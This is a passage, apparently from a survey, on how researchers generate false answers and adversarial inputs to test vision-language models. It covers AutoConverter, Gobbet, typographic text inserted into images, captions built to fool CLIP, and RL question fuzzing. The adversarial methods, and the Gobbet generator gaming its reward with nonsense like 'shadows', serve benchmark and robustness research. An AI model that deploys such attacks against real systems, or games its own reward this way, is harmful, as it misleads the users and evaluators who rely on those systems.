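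The assignment can also override the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.1 and, for a second question, "15 cars" has a weight of −0.30 and the next-best candidate has −2.00. Assigning "15 cars" to the first question gives a total of −0.23 − 2.00 = −2.23. Assigning it to the second question and "ten cars" to the first gives −0.50 − 0.30 = −0.80, which is better but leaves the first question with two correct options. Such a shortage should be rare with thousands of answers to choose from, but the formula only penalizes true answers and does not exclude them.

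Zellers and colleagues set λ by having people answer 100 questions at each of several values. They chose 0.1 for answers and 0.01 for reasons, at which people scored roughly 90%. On the finished test, a majority vote of five people was correct on 91.0% of 200 questions, while the best model of the time scored 65.1%. The 9% of questions that people missed include hard questions as well as unfair ones.

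Neither probability takes the picture into account. If a man is crossing the street while talking on the phone, "crossing the street" and "talking on the phone" are both relevant to the question "What is he doing?", and neither entails the other. The formula would give one a very high score as a distractor for the other, although both are true. The distractors also fit the pictures poorly. When Zellers and colleagues withheld the question from their own model, it still scored 48.3%.

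### AutoConverter step by step

AutoConverter uses a multimodal model for every step, so each step can draw on the picture. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025, *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*) built it to turn open-ended questions into multiple-choice ones and so avoid the scoring problem described above. On the VQA v2 dataset, the official scoring program gave GPT-4o 32%, but its accuracy was 88% after people corrected the scoring.

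The system consists of GPT-4o with different prompts for different roles.

1. Five proposers each write several distractors and a reason for each one. Each proposer covers one type of error: misunderstood concepts, misread images, faulty reasoning, mistakes in processing data, and question bias, which means answers that seem right from the wording of the question.
2. A reviewer comments on each distractor, and the proposer revises it. The comments aim to make distractors harder and to remove any that are too close to the correct answer.
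3. A selector picks the three most difficult distractors from the pool.
4. A correctness evaluator compares them with the correct answer and gives the whole question a score from 1 to 5. A 5 means strong confidence that only one option is correct, and a 1 means that the question is ambiguous or has several correct options.
5. If the score is below 4, a refiner rewrites the distractors using the evaluator's feedback, and the evaluator scores the question again. This stops once the score reaches 4 or after three rounds.

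For the ten-car photograph, the image proposer might write "9 cars" because a viewer could miss the one behind the van. The concept proposer might write "13 cars" because someone could count vans as cars. If the selector picked "at least five cars", the evaluator should give it a low score, and the refiner could replace it with "5 cars".

Asking for a specific error helps make an answer false as well as plausible, because the error explains why the answer is wrong. One geometry question asks for the radius of a circle with a triangle inside it. One side of the triangle is the diameter and the other two are 8 and 15 inches long, so the diameter is 17 inches and the radius is 8.5. AutoConverter offered 17 (the diameter instead of the radius), 23 (the sum of the two shorter sides) and 9.5 (a slip in halving 17). A simple prompt for three distractors produced 7.5, 10 and 12, which are also wrong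 but do not correspond to any obvious mistake.

The explanation only helps if it is right. For "13 cars", it depends on whether the question counts vans as cars.

Scoring the question again after each revision also matters, because rewriting can introduce new flaws. Balepur and colleagues asked three language models to repair badly written questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Of the rewritten questions, 56 to 68% contained a new error, although the share with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64 to 68%.

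### What people found in 2,400 questions

Zhang and colleagues applied AutoConverter to 9,450 questions from 20 datasets, replacing any existing distractors. Six PhD students then checked every question that scored below 5 and a random sample of those that scored 5.

| Score | Questions | Checked by people | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 103 | 51% |
| 2 | 162 | 162 | 51% |
| 3 | 399 | 399 | 63% |
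| 4 | 635 | 635 | 84% |
| 5 | 8,151 | 1,101 | 95% |

The score is informative, but the refiner's threshold of 4 is low, since 16% of the questions with a 4 were flawed. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping only questions with a 5 in future tests. Questions with a 1 were no worse than those with a 2, and about half of these questions were fine.

Multiplying the number of questions in each row of the table by that row's share of invalid questions gives roughly 380 flawed questions with scores from 1 to 4 and 410 with a score of 5. If the sample is representative, the evaluator missed roughly half of the flawed questions, giving them its top score.

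Much of this is due to mistaken reference answers. The students traced 59% of the errors to the source datasets and the rest to AutoConverter. The evaluator checks the distractors on the assumption that the recorded answer is correct, so it is not designed to detect a wrong one, such as "10 cars" when there are 11. According to Zhang and colleagues, only about 2% of the questions with a score of 5 would be flawed without the errors in the source datasets.

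Removing all questions the students found to be wrong left 9,018, which form a test called VMCBench. It still contains flawed questions, because nobody checked 7,050 (8,151 − 1,101) of those with a 5. If 5% of these are flawed, as in the sample, that is about 350 questions, or 3.9% of VMCBench. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 260 to 440.

The students' judgments are not certain either. For *Healthy LLMs?*, two experts judged whether 150 generated questions were valid and agreed on 81% of them. Most questions were valid, so the experts would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.39. *Healthy LLMs?* also tested a language model as a checker on an early, low-quality set of questions. Discarding the questions it flagged would have cut the error rate from about 16% to about 8%, but would also have removed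 44% of the questions.

### Difficulty that comes from unfair questions

To see what each part of AutoConverter contributes, Zhang and colleagues removed parts one at a time and generated new distractors for MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. They measured the average accuracy of four models and the evaluator's average score.

| Distractors | Average accuracy | Correctness score |
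|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 41.8% | 4.59 |
| Simple prompt | 46.0% | 4.59 |
| AutoConverter | 40.7% | 4.69 |
| AutoConverter without the reviewer | 42.7% | 4.64 |
| AutoConverter without the refiner | 37.8% | 4.28 |

The full system made the questions slightly harder for the models than the human-written distractors, and clearly harder than the simple prompt. The version without the refiner looks harder still, but it also has the lowest correctness score in the table, so some of the missing 2.9 points may come from questions with more than one correct option. The correctness scores somewhat favor the refiner, because it works from the same evaluator's feedback until the score is high enough.

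How much accuracy invalid questions cost can be estimated with a simple model. Suppose a share f of the questions has two correct options, only one of which is marked as correct. A perfect model answers all the other questions correctly and picks at random between the two correct options on these. Its measured accuracy is

(1 − f) × 1 + f × ½ = 1 − f/2

With f = 5%, a perfect model scores 97.5%. If the reference answer is wrong and the true answer is among the distractors, a perfect model always chooses the true answer and loses the point, so a share g of such questions lowers its score by g rather than g/2.

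These assumptions also give a rough estimate for VMCBench. If 3.9% of the questions are flawed and 59% of those have a mistaken reference answer, then g is about 2.3% and f is about 1.6%. A perfect model would score at most about 97% if the true answer is always among the options. This limit hardly affected the comparison of models in the original study, where the best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 85.0%, but it would matter when comparing two models that both score around 96%.

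The same reasoning helps estimate how much of the difficulty added by the refiner comes from unfair questions. If a fraction f of questions have two correct options, a model that would otherwise be right with probability a has a measured accuracy of a × (1 − f/2). For accuracy to fall 2.9 points from 40.7%, about another 14% of questions would need to have two correct options. The drop in the correctness score suggests a smaller increase. If that drop came from questions falling from a 5 to a 3, about a fifth of questions would have fallen, which would make another 6 or 7% of questions invalid at the validity rates in the human check. On these assumptions, unfair questions explain a little under half of the extra difficulty, and the rest is real difficulty.

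Balepur and colleagues found a similar mixture in MMLU-Pro, a revision of the MMLU exam questions with additional distractors written by language models. Ten models averaged 63% accuracy on it, compared with 79% on MMLU. An automatic checker found distractors that were actually correct in 22% of questions, up from 10% in MMLU. By the formula above, having two correct options in another 12% of questions would lower an accuracy of 79% by about 5 points, roughly a third of the difference. The checker also found implausible distractors in 17% of questions, up from 7%.

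## False answers selected because a model falls for them

A generator can find misleading answers by testing them on a target model instead of predicting which ones will work. It proposes false answers, records the target's responses, and learns to propose more of the kind that the target accepts. This shows that an answer misleads the target, but not why. A model might accept "15 cars" because the cars in the photograph overlap and are hard to count, in which case other models will probably accept it too. But it might accept "daylight" as the number of cars because of a quirk of its training. Testing the same answers on other models helps to distinguish a general weakness from such a quirk. This test keeps the images and questions the same, whereas a test of transfer between datasets changes them.

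### A reward for answers that the target accepts

In *Good, Better, Best* (2019), Lu, Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward. They named their method Gobbet in a revised version published in 2022.

Lu and colleagues targeted RevisitedVQA, a small network from 2016. It takes an image, a question and one answer, and outputs a score for how likely the answer is to be correct. In a multiple-choice test, it picks the option with the highest score. Lu and colleagues left the network unchanged and used only its scores, not its internal parameters.

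The generator is another small network. It receives features of the image and the average of the question's word vectors, and it assigns a probability to each of 1,516 common answers from the Visual7W dataset. The three most probable ones become the distractors, so the generator selects phrases and never writes new ones. During training, each proposed distractor d earns the reward

R(d) = −1, if d means the same as the correct answer

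R(d) = J(i, q, d), otherwise

where J(i, q, d) is the target's score for d, given the image i and the question q. If RevisitedVQA gives "15 cars" a score of 0.6, the generator earns 0.6. For "ten cars" it earns −1, however high the score. A separate language model, BERT, decides whether two answers mean the same.

Training looks for the generator parameters θ that make the expected reward as large as possible, or equivalently make L(θ) = −E[R(d)] as small as possible. Ordinary training would need to know how the reward changes when θ changes slightly, but the generator picks whole phrases and sees only a score for each. The policy gradient gets around this:

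∇L(θ) = −E[R(d) ∇ log G(d)]

G(d) is the probability that the generator assigns to d. In practice, the program draws several answers and looks up the reward for each. It then adjusts θ to make each answer more probable in proportion to its reward, or less probable if the reward is negative.

The effect is easiest to see in the raw scores that the generator converts into probabilities. On average, one step changes the raw score of answer d in proportion to

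G(d) × (R(d) − average reward)

Suppose the pool has only four answers to the question about the ten cars, each with a probability of 0.25. The target's scores are invented for this example.

| Answer | Target's score | Reward | Reward minus average (0.2) | Change in raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten cars | 0.9 | −1 | −1.2 | −0.30 |
| 15 cars | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.10 |
| 12 cars | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.05 |
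| daylight | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.15 |

If the target happens to give "daylight" a high score, "daylight" receives the most reward. The reward doesn't require an answer to fit the question or to mislead any other model or person.

The penalty also misses true answers that are not synonyms, such as "at least five cars", which could earn a high reward. In one published example with a similar problem, the question is what the sky looks like, the recorded answer is "stormy", and RevisitedVQA chose the generated distractor "cloudy". A stormy sky is usually cloudy, so this choice may not have been a mistake.

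### From 64.8% to 0.01%

Lu and colleagues tested the distractors on RevisitedVQA and on two other models, TellingVQA and MCB, which were not used to train the generator. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Distractors | RevisitedVQA (target) | TellingVQA | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, written by people | 64.8% | 55.6% | 62.2% |
| Adversarial matching | 71.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Gobbet, reward only | 0.01% | 86.5% | 26.5% |
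| Gobbet, with pre-training | 49.1% | 33.7% | 37.5% |

The version trained only on the reward succeeded almost perfectly by its own measure. RevisitedVQA's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 0.01%, far below guessing, so it nearly always scored some distractor above the correct answer. In the published examples, the generator achieved this by choosing "shadows" and variations on "daylight" for all five questions. For a question about how many black cows a picture shows, it offered "shadows", "during daylight" and "in the daytime".

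TellingVQA scored 86.5% with these distractors, about 31 points higher than with human-written ones. The generator had made the test much easier for TellingVQA, although it was much harder for another model. People would presumably find the generated distractors easier too.

MCB fell to 26.5%, close to guessing, so it shared the weakness. The training data probably explains why. RevisitedVQA and MCB both learn from correct and incorrect options, whereas TellingVQA learns only from correct answers. Chao and colleagues found that some phrases in Visual7W seldom appear as distractors. If "daylight" is one of them, RevisitedVQA and MCB could both have learned that it tends to be right, whatever the question. Successful transfer therefore does not by itself prove a general weakness in seeing or counting, because two models can share a quirk they learned from the same faulty options.

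Averaging accuracy over the three models would hide this. The average is 37.7% with the reward-only distractors and 40.1% with the pre-trained version, which would make "shadows" look like the better distractor.

For the pre-trained version, Lu and colleagues trained the generator for 80 passes through the data to predict correct answers, then switched to the reward. For the question about the cows, of which there were three, this version produced "two", "four" and "one". The formula for the raw scores suggests why the nonsense disappeared. The change is proportional to G(d), and after pre-training the generator gives "daylight" almost no probability for a counting question, so it rarely produces that answer and rarely receives the reward for it. Lu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that pre-training provides a better starting point and keeps the generator out of a poor local solution.

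The attack became weaker on its target, which now scored 49.1%, but it lowered the accuracy of all three models. The other two lost more accuracy (21.9 and 24.7 points) than the target did (15.8 points). The attack therefore transfers well, but this result also makes it unclear how much the target's feedback contributed. A generator with pre-training and no reward would show this, but the comparison does not include one.

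### Retraining on the generated distractors

Lu and colleagues also retrained two of the models with distractors from the pre-trained generator. These replaced the original distractors for every question in one version and for half the questions in the other.

| Distractors in training | MCB, original test | MCB, generated test | RevisitedVQA, original test | RevisitedVQA, generated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
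| Original | 62.2% | 37.5% | 64.8% | 49.1% |
| Generated | 43.9% | 79.7% | 39.8% | 78.8% |
| Half of each | 61.1% | 65.4% | 55.0% | 75.2% |

With the mixture, accuracy on the generated distractors rose by 27.9 points for MCB and 26.1 for RevisitedVQA. On the original test, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points for MCB but by 9.8 for RevisitedVQA.

Lu and colleagues take the gain as evidence of more robust models, but it seems more likely that MCB learned which phrases the generator tends to choose. After training on generated distractors alone, it scored 79.7% with such distractors, much more than it ever scored with the original ones, but only 43.9% on the original test (middle row of the table). If it had become better at understanding pictures, it should have improved on both.

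*SUREON* (2026), a test about surgical videos, guards against this shortcut by drawing the distractors for each question at random from the output of three language models. According to the paper, distractors from a single language model share patterns of wording, which become especially easy to exploit when a model trains on such distractors.

### Asking a model what it would confuse

Another way to generate false answers is to ask a model directly which one would be hardest to reject. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues, 2024) tested this with photographs of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food. LLaVA 1.5 named the class most similar to the correct one, such as another make of car. GPT-4V named a false class and wrote a sentence to make it more convincing. Qraitem and colleagues then added the false text to the image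 and asked four models, all from 2023, to choose the correct class from a list that included the false ones.

| Text in the image | GPT-4V | LLaVA 1.5 | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT4-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 50.8% | 60.2% | 27.7% | 52.9% |
| Random class | 66.0% | 27.3% | 26.8% | 25.6% | 36.4% |
| Most similar class by CLIP | 38.9% | 18.3% | 20.6% | 25.7% | 25.9% |
| Class named by LLaVA 1.5 | 50.9% | 13.2% | 22.2% | 25.3% | 27.9% |
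| Class and sentence by GPT-4V | 31.8% | 9.9% | 14.9% | 22.4% | 19.7% |

The paper's headline drop of up to 33% is in percentage points, as average accuracy fell from 52.9% to 19.7%. It also includes the effect of GPT-4V's sentence. The class that LLaVA named lowered the average by 25 points without any sentence, compared with 16.5 points for a random class.

The method relies on the model's own report of which classes it would confuse, and never tests whether it does confuse them. Choosing false answers this way was not clearly better than choosing them by CLIP similarity, which gave a slightly lower average accuracy. LLaVA's choices lowered LLaVA's own accuracy more than CLIP's did (to 13.2%, against 18.3%), but CLIP's choices lowered GPT-4V's accuracy more (to 38.9%, against 50.9%). LLaVA's answers therefore seem to contain some information specific to LLaVA.

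GPT-4V's attack worked at least as well on LLaVA and InstructBLIP as on GPT-4V itself. It lowered the accuracy of GPT-4V and LLaVA by 40.9 points each and that of InstructBLIP by 45.3. MiniGPT4-2 lost only 5.3 points, probably because it was poor at reading text in images and had little accuracy to lose.

The only check that a false answer is actually false is that its class must differ from the recorded one. This works reasonably well for dog breeds and car models, where one label normally excludes the others, but it would not work for open questions, where two different answers can both be true.

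### Questions that at least one model fails

*ConMe* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used one strong model to look for the weaknesses of four others. GPT-4V and the four open models each described the same photograph. GPT-4V then compared the descriptions and wrote questions about details the other models had missed, giving each question a correct answer and several false ones. The four models answered these questions by choosing between two options at a time, and the program discarded every item that all four got right. The models also answered in their own words, and GPT-4V used those answers to write a second, harder round of questions, which the program filtered again. The process produced 24,347 items from 919 photographs.

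The feedback therefore consists of the models' words and their errors. Huang and colleagues compared the resulting test with SugarCrepe, an earlier test for which a language model wrote the false descriptions without seeing the images. Guessing would score 50% on both.

| Model | Used to select items | SugarCrepe | ConMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5-7b | yes | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| LLaVA 1.6-7b | yes | 89.2% | 57.5% |
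| InstructBLIP Flan-T5 | yes | 91.4% | 58.5% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7b | yes | 82.5% | 53.6% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | no | 92.0% | 79.7% |
| Idefics2-8b | no | 85.5% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4V | wrote them | 91.2% | 80.1% |

The four models used for selection lost about 31 points on average, and the two new ones about 14. Much of this difference comes directly from the filter. Suppose four models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and all four are right on the same 50. Removing those 50 leaves each model with 30 correct answers out of 50, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 60% even though the remaining questions are unchanged. LLaVA 1.6 scored about 80% on the second round before filtering, roughly 10 points below its SugarCrepe score, and filtering lowered its accuracy by another 22 points.

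The two new models' losses of 12 and 15 points are therefore better estimates of how much harder the test is. GPT-4V lost a similar 11 points, though it had written the questions and answers.

The pipeline has no separate step to check that a false answer is false. Huang and colleagues reviewed items by hand until they had 1,000 valid ones, and found errors in about 20% of the items they reviewed. The seven models averaged 64.8% on the valid items and 65.3% on the full set, so the errors hardly affected the averages. A 20% error rate is still high for anyone who wants to use the false answers individually, for example as claims to put to a model.

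*CineMME* (2026), a test of video understanding, gives its distractor generator the reasoning steps a model used to confirm the correct answer and rule out the original distractors. It then prompts the generator to write distractors that are harder for the model to reject.

### Four conditions for deceiving CLIP

A target's reaction is not enough to show that a false answer is any good, as "shadows" demonstrated. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?*, made success depend on four conditions. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrites the true caption of an image, and the new caption counts as a success only if

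1. CLIP finds it more similar to the image than the true caption,
2. it does not entail the true caption, according to several models that judge entailment,
3. it differs from the true caption by fewer words than half the length of an average caption, and
4. it follows the instructions, which rule out easy tricks such as adding "not".

Each condition gets a 1 if the caption meets it and a 0 if it does not. The success rate over M captions is

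R = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄)

so a single failure makes the whole product 0. In one example, the true caption says that a baby on a bed is reaching for the keys of a laptop. The generated caption has the baby accidentally typing an email, and CLIP gave it a similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.34 for the true one.

With four attempts per image and no special training, the language model deceived CLIP for 37.29% of the images, but it met all four conditions for only 19.19%. It failed at least one of the extra conditions for nearly half of the images on which it deceived CLIP.

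Ahn and colleagues then trained the language model on its own successful captions. They had it write 64 captions per image, kept those that met all four conditions, and chose among them to make the added and removed words as varied as possible. This raised the success rate to 42.10%. When they didn't select for variety, the success rate was about the same, but the model used a few changes more often, such as adding the word "vintage".

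The second condition is meant to exclude true captions, but like adversarial matching it can miss some, because a caption can fail to entail the original and still be true of the picture. For example, a baby who reaches for a laptop's keys may well be typing by accident, and the original caption does not rule this out. Five people checked 50 generated captions for videos and largely agreed with the automatic judgment (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.91), but they too were judging whether the captions met this condition.

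Captions selected for their effect on CLIP transferred fairly well to other models. They succeeded in 42.10% of cases on CLIP, 29.37% on SigLIP, 25.40% on NegCLIP and 19.84% on BLIP. Self-training roughly doubled the success rate on all four models compared with the untrained generator, so it taught the generator more than the quirks of CLIP. Still, the success rate was 30 to 53% lower on the other models than on CLIP, and all four models do the same basic task of matching pictures with text.

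### When more training makes transfer worse

*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software testing technique that runs a program on many automatically varied inputs until it fails. The method trains a generator to write questions instead of answers. The false answers are the target model's incorrect responses to those questions.

The generator, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes several questions about the same image and the same ability, such as counting or judging distance. The questions vary in style, for example by adding a negation or a hypothetical change. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answers them, and a judge labels each result:

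- 1 if the target's answer is wrong,
- 0 if it is right,
- −1 if nobody could answer the question from the image.

As in Gobbet, the −1 keeps the generator from earning credit in an invalid way. From each group, the program takes a question with the highest label, q⁺, and one with the lowest, q⁻. Training then minimizes

−log σ(β × [log(π(q⁺) ÷ π(q⁻)) − log(π₀(q⁺) ÷ π₀(q⁻))])

plus a term that keeps the generator close to its starting point. Here π is the probability that the generator gives to a question, π₀ is the same probability before this stage of training, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the generator comes to favor q⁺ over q⁻ more strongly than it did at the start. The procedure then repeats with new questions.

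GPT-4o judges each result by labeling it five times. The program accepts the majority label if at least four labels agree and GPT-4o reports high confidence. Otherwise, a person decides. The accepted labels matched human annotations in 88.12% of cases, so some of the supposed failures may be correct answers.

After four rounds, the target's accuracy on the generated questions had fallen from 86.58% to 65.53%. Xu and colleagues then tested other models on questions that had not been selected using those models' responses. GPT-4o scored 83.86%, Qwen3-VL-32B 73.78% and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B 67.45%. They say these scores are lower than with questions from an untrained generator, but they do not list the scores for comparison. Another table in the paper gives GPT-4o a failure rate of 34.47%, which contradicts its score of 83.86% and exactly matches the failure rate implied by the target's 65.53%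 accuracy.

The target model's failure rate kept rising with every round, but the rate on three other models peaked at about the fourth round and sometimes fell afterwards. The generator apparently first found weaknesses that the models shared, then ones specific to the target. Xu and colleagues therefore stopped after the fourth round.

One weakness the models share is counting. They were generally reliable with small numbers, but their accuracy dropped sharply when there were more than five objects. A wrong count for a photograph of ten cars is therefore likely to mislead more than one model.

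### Rewarding variety

Another way to keep a generator from settling on a quirk is to pay it less for repeating itself. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, also trained a generator of questions, with the reward

R = a × (s + w) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V)

V is 1 for a valid question and 0 for an invalid one, and C is 1 if the target answers correctly. The generator therefore gets a reward only for a valid question that the target gets wrong, and a penalty for an invalid one. The term s is high when the question differs in meaning from earlier successful questions about the same image, w is high when its first two words are rare among those questions, and a and b are constants.

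Without the two terms for variety, the target failed 66.70% of the valid questions, but the generator kept producing similar questions, such as ones beginning with "How many". With both terms, the failure rate fell to 47.58%, while the number of different skills in the questions rose from 108 to 126. On the same target, the ConMe method's questions had a failure rate of 39.89% and covered 107 skills. A high failure rate can mean that a generator is repeatedly targeting one weakness, as Gobbet did with "shadows".

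Jain, Yang and colleagues also compared three target models to see which weaknesses persist. On questions about recognizing signs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed 57.5%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 49.2% and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B 49.9%. On questions about detecting fine differences, the failure rates were 58.2%, 44.4% and 12.2%. Sign recognition looks like a general weakness, while better models seem to overcome the difficulty with fine differences, although all three models come from one developer and may share training data.

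### Mistakes that several models make

To mislead many models, a generator can start from errors that many models have made. *OmniVCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about figures from cell biology. A varied group of models answered each question twelve times in their own words, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Answers that scored 2 or less became candidates, with preference for errors that several models shared. A language model rewrote the candidates to match the correct answer in style and detail, and a reviewer selected five, each between 0.95 and 1.25 times as long as the correct answer. The best model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 55.09% on the resulting six-option questions, where guessing would score about 17%.

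An error that several models make is less likely to be one model's quirk, but it can be a sign that the reference answer is wrong, as with the suspicious MMStar questions that Degtiarev and colleagues found. Li and colleagues had three biologists check every question independently and kept only the questions that all three approved, which removed 23%.

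## What it means for a generator not to depend on one dataset

Gobbet can only choose from 1,516 answers that are common in Visual7W, so anyone who wanted to use it on medical scans or bar charts would have to compile a new list and retrain it. Chung and colleagues claim to have avoided this limitation. In their paper on driving models, they call their way of generating false answers "dataset-agnostic" in the abstract and "dataset-independent" in the introduction, but they define neither term. They contrast their framework with earlier work that assembled fixed collections of typographic attacks, so they probably mean a procedure that can write false answers for any set of questions and answers.

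### From "10 cars" to "15 cars"

The generator is a language model with written instructions. In the paper's notation,

â = l(q, a)

where q is the question, a the reference answer, l the language model and â the false answer. If q asks how many cars are in the scene and a is "10 cars", then â might be "15 cars". For an image with K questions, the generator writes one false answer for each of the K pairs.

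The false answer should be the opposite of the answer a but still respond to the question q. A count has no opposite, so the instructions contain a rule for each type of question. For quantities, the model has to change the number and keep the noun. For yes-or-no questions, it has to add a false explanation instead of just writing "yes" or "no". Other rules cover places, objects, colors, reasons and the next action of the car. A false answer can have at most ten words, and a few worked examples show the model what to write.

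The formula does not use the image, so the generator is easy to move to any other dataset that has a table of questions and answers. For the same reason, the generator cannot check its output against the image.

### What the driving tests measured

Chung and colleagues generated false answers with the multimodal model LLaVA and wrote some by hand. They tested models on 1,000 questions from LingoQA, a dataset of real traffic scenes, and on more than 300 questions about 100 images from a driving simulator. They added the false text to the images and compared each model's answers with and without it. The table shows the share of answers that stayed exactly the same.

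| Model | Counting, simulated images | LingoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.195 | 0.319 |
| Imp | 0.190 | 0.524 |
| VILA | 0.170 | 0.474 |
| LLaVA | 0.345 | 0.505 |

A low score means the added text changed many answers. Counts changed more often than the longer answers in LingoQA, and Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that short answers are easier to influence. Exact agreement is a crude measure for sentences, since a model can reword an answer without changing its meaning. Chung and colleagues also used Lingo-Judge, an automatic judge made for LingoQA, and got similar scores of 0.33 to 0.54. For Imp and LLaVA, however, the judge found less agreement than the exact comparison did, which is odd because two identical answers should always agree.

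These scores measure how often an answer changed, but not what it changed to. Suppose a model answers 100 counting questions and 17 of its answers stay the same, for a score of 0.17. The other 83 might include 60 that match the false count, 15 that are wrong in some other way, and 8 that correct an earlier mistake. The score would be the same if only 5 matched the false count. The paper gives neither an attack success rate nor a misleading rate for these tests.

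Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the false answers. Chung and colleagues report no control with harmless text, such as the name of a shop, to show how often any text in the picture changes a count. This matters because Steinberg and Gal's experiments suggest that reading and counting can interfere with each other even when the text contains no number.

Another comparison in the driving paper points the same way. With a single false answer in the image, 39 to 48.5% of the counts stayed the same. With false answers to several questions at once, only 1 to 4% did. Most of the extra text was presumably about something other than the count in question, although some of it may have contained numbers. (The paper does not explain why the figures for a single false answer are higher here than in the table above.)

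*SceneTAP* (2024) shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation of an attack success rate. It describes a method for adding misleading text that suits the scene and tests it on three datasets, including LingoQA. On open-ended questions, the average attack success rate was 62.10%, but it was 47.19% without any attack, so the attack added about 15 points. Two simpler ways of adding text raised the rate by less than one point, to 47.93% and 47.39%.

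### Five questions about independence

A generator can be independent of a dataset in some ways and tied to it in others. Five questions separate the main senses of "dataset-agnostic":

- Does the generator choose from the dataset's own list of answers?
- Did its makers train it on the dataset?
- Do its prompt and examples assume one domain?
- Does it need the reference answer?
- Does it work on other datasets?

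| | Chung and colleagues | Gobbet | GroundAttack | AutoConverter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the dataset's answer list | no | yes, 1,516 answers from Visual7W | no | no |
| Trained on the dataset | no | yes | no | no |
| Assumes one domain | yes, driving | has no prompt | partly, video questions | no |
| Needs the reference answer | yes | only in training | yes | yes |
| Tested on | two driving datasets | Visual7W | NExT-QA and MMStar | 20 datasets |

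GroundAttack, AutoConverter and the generator of Chung and colleagues are independent of any dataset by the first two criteria. All three use general language models, which can write phrases that no dataset contains. Gobbet's pool is narrower because Lu and colleagues included only answers that passed a frequency threshold of 20. It covers 2% of the answer choices in the training and validation data.

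Saying that a generator was "not trained on the dataset" means less for general language models than it once did. Their developers train them on huge amounts of web text, which may include public test questions. Zhang and colleagues, who built GroundAttack, point out that outsiders can't check whether the training text is separate from the test data. A model that writes good false answers for a well-known dataset may therefore have seen its questions during training.

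The prompt used by Chung and colleagues is specific to autonomous driving. It gives the language model the role of a specialist in wrong answers about driving, and one of its rules concerns a car's next action. Adapting the prompt to X-rays would mean rewriting the role, that rule and most of the examples, though the counting rule would work unchanged. Their tests provide no evidence about other domains, since both datasets consist of traffic scenes. Part of the false text also came from people instead of the generator. Their results support a claim about driving questions, which is much narrower than "dataset-agnostic" suggests.

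GroundAttack has separate instructions for describing photographs and videos, but its prompt for writing distractors is about videos. It mentions the order of events and gives one example, about two dogs. Zhang and colleagues used the same prompt on the still images of MMStar. They write that the method's effect may vary with the dataset and that they don't claim it works everywhere.

AutoConverter has the best evidence of the four. Zhang and colleagues, who built it, applied it to 12 open-ended and 8 multiple-choice datasets, covering everyday photographs, exam questions, text in images, documents and charts. The human checks covered questions from across this collection, so they are good evidence that its distractors are usually false in many domains. The evidence on difficulty is narrower, because the researchers compared the new distractors with human-written ones on only three datasets,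 all of which contain exam questions, mathematics or scientific diagrams. On these datasets, models scored about the same or lower with AutoConverter's distractors.

Gobbet has the unexpected advantage that, once trained, it can propose answers to a question with no recorded answer, because its network receives only the image and the question. But training used the reference answer to penalize correct answers, and nothing replaces that penalty afterwards, so the network could offer "ten" as a false answer to the question about the ten cars.

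### Independence from the target model

Whether a generator depends on one dataset is separate from whether it depends on one target model. Gobbet with pre-training lowered the accuracy of three models, but only on Visual7W. A generator could also work on twenty datasets but mislead only one model. The word "transferable" in the title of the driving paper refers to models, not datasets.

Chung and colleagues did not select their false answers by testing them on a target model, and the same answers changed the responses of all four models. LLaVA generated most of these answers, yet its counts changed the least, so the answers don't seem to have exploited a weakness specific to LLaVA. AutoConverter doesn't use any target's responses either, but GPT-4o performs every step, including choosing the hardest distractors. The distractors it chooses may not be the hardest for other models.

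### Charts from one source, tests on two others

A tester can check whether a generator depends on one dataset by building it with that dataset and using it on another. *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) did this with charts. Its generator changes a chart's design without changing the data, for example by adding a 3D effect to the bars, and predicts the wrong answer that the new design will cause. If one bar in a chart of cars per street stands for 10, the generator might redraw the chart and predict that a reader will now answer "15". The false answer appears nowhere in the input, so the target model has to arrive at it by misreading the chart.

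The worked examples for the generator come from AttackViz, which Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues built as follows.

1. They took charts and questions from PlotQA, a dataset based on sources such as the World Bank's open data.
2. A program applied 11 known misleading design techniques to the charts.
3. Three multimodal models answered each question about the original chart and about the altered one.
4. The program kept a pair of charts if most of the models were right about the original and wrong about the altered chart, and if their wrong answers agreed.
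5. The most common wrong answer, or the average if the answers were numbers, became the recorded false answer.

Only 17.9% of the candidates passed the filter. Before filtering, the altered charts lowered the three models' accuracy from 63.4% to 53.0%. On the pairs that passed, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 13.2%. AttackViz therefore collects cases in which the techniques worked unusually well, and its false answers are mistakes that models actually made. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues also processed two other datasets, ChartQA and ChartX, in this way and used them only for testing.

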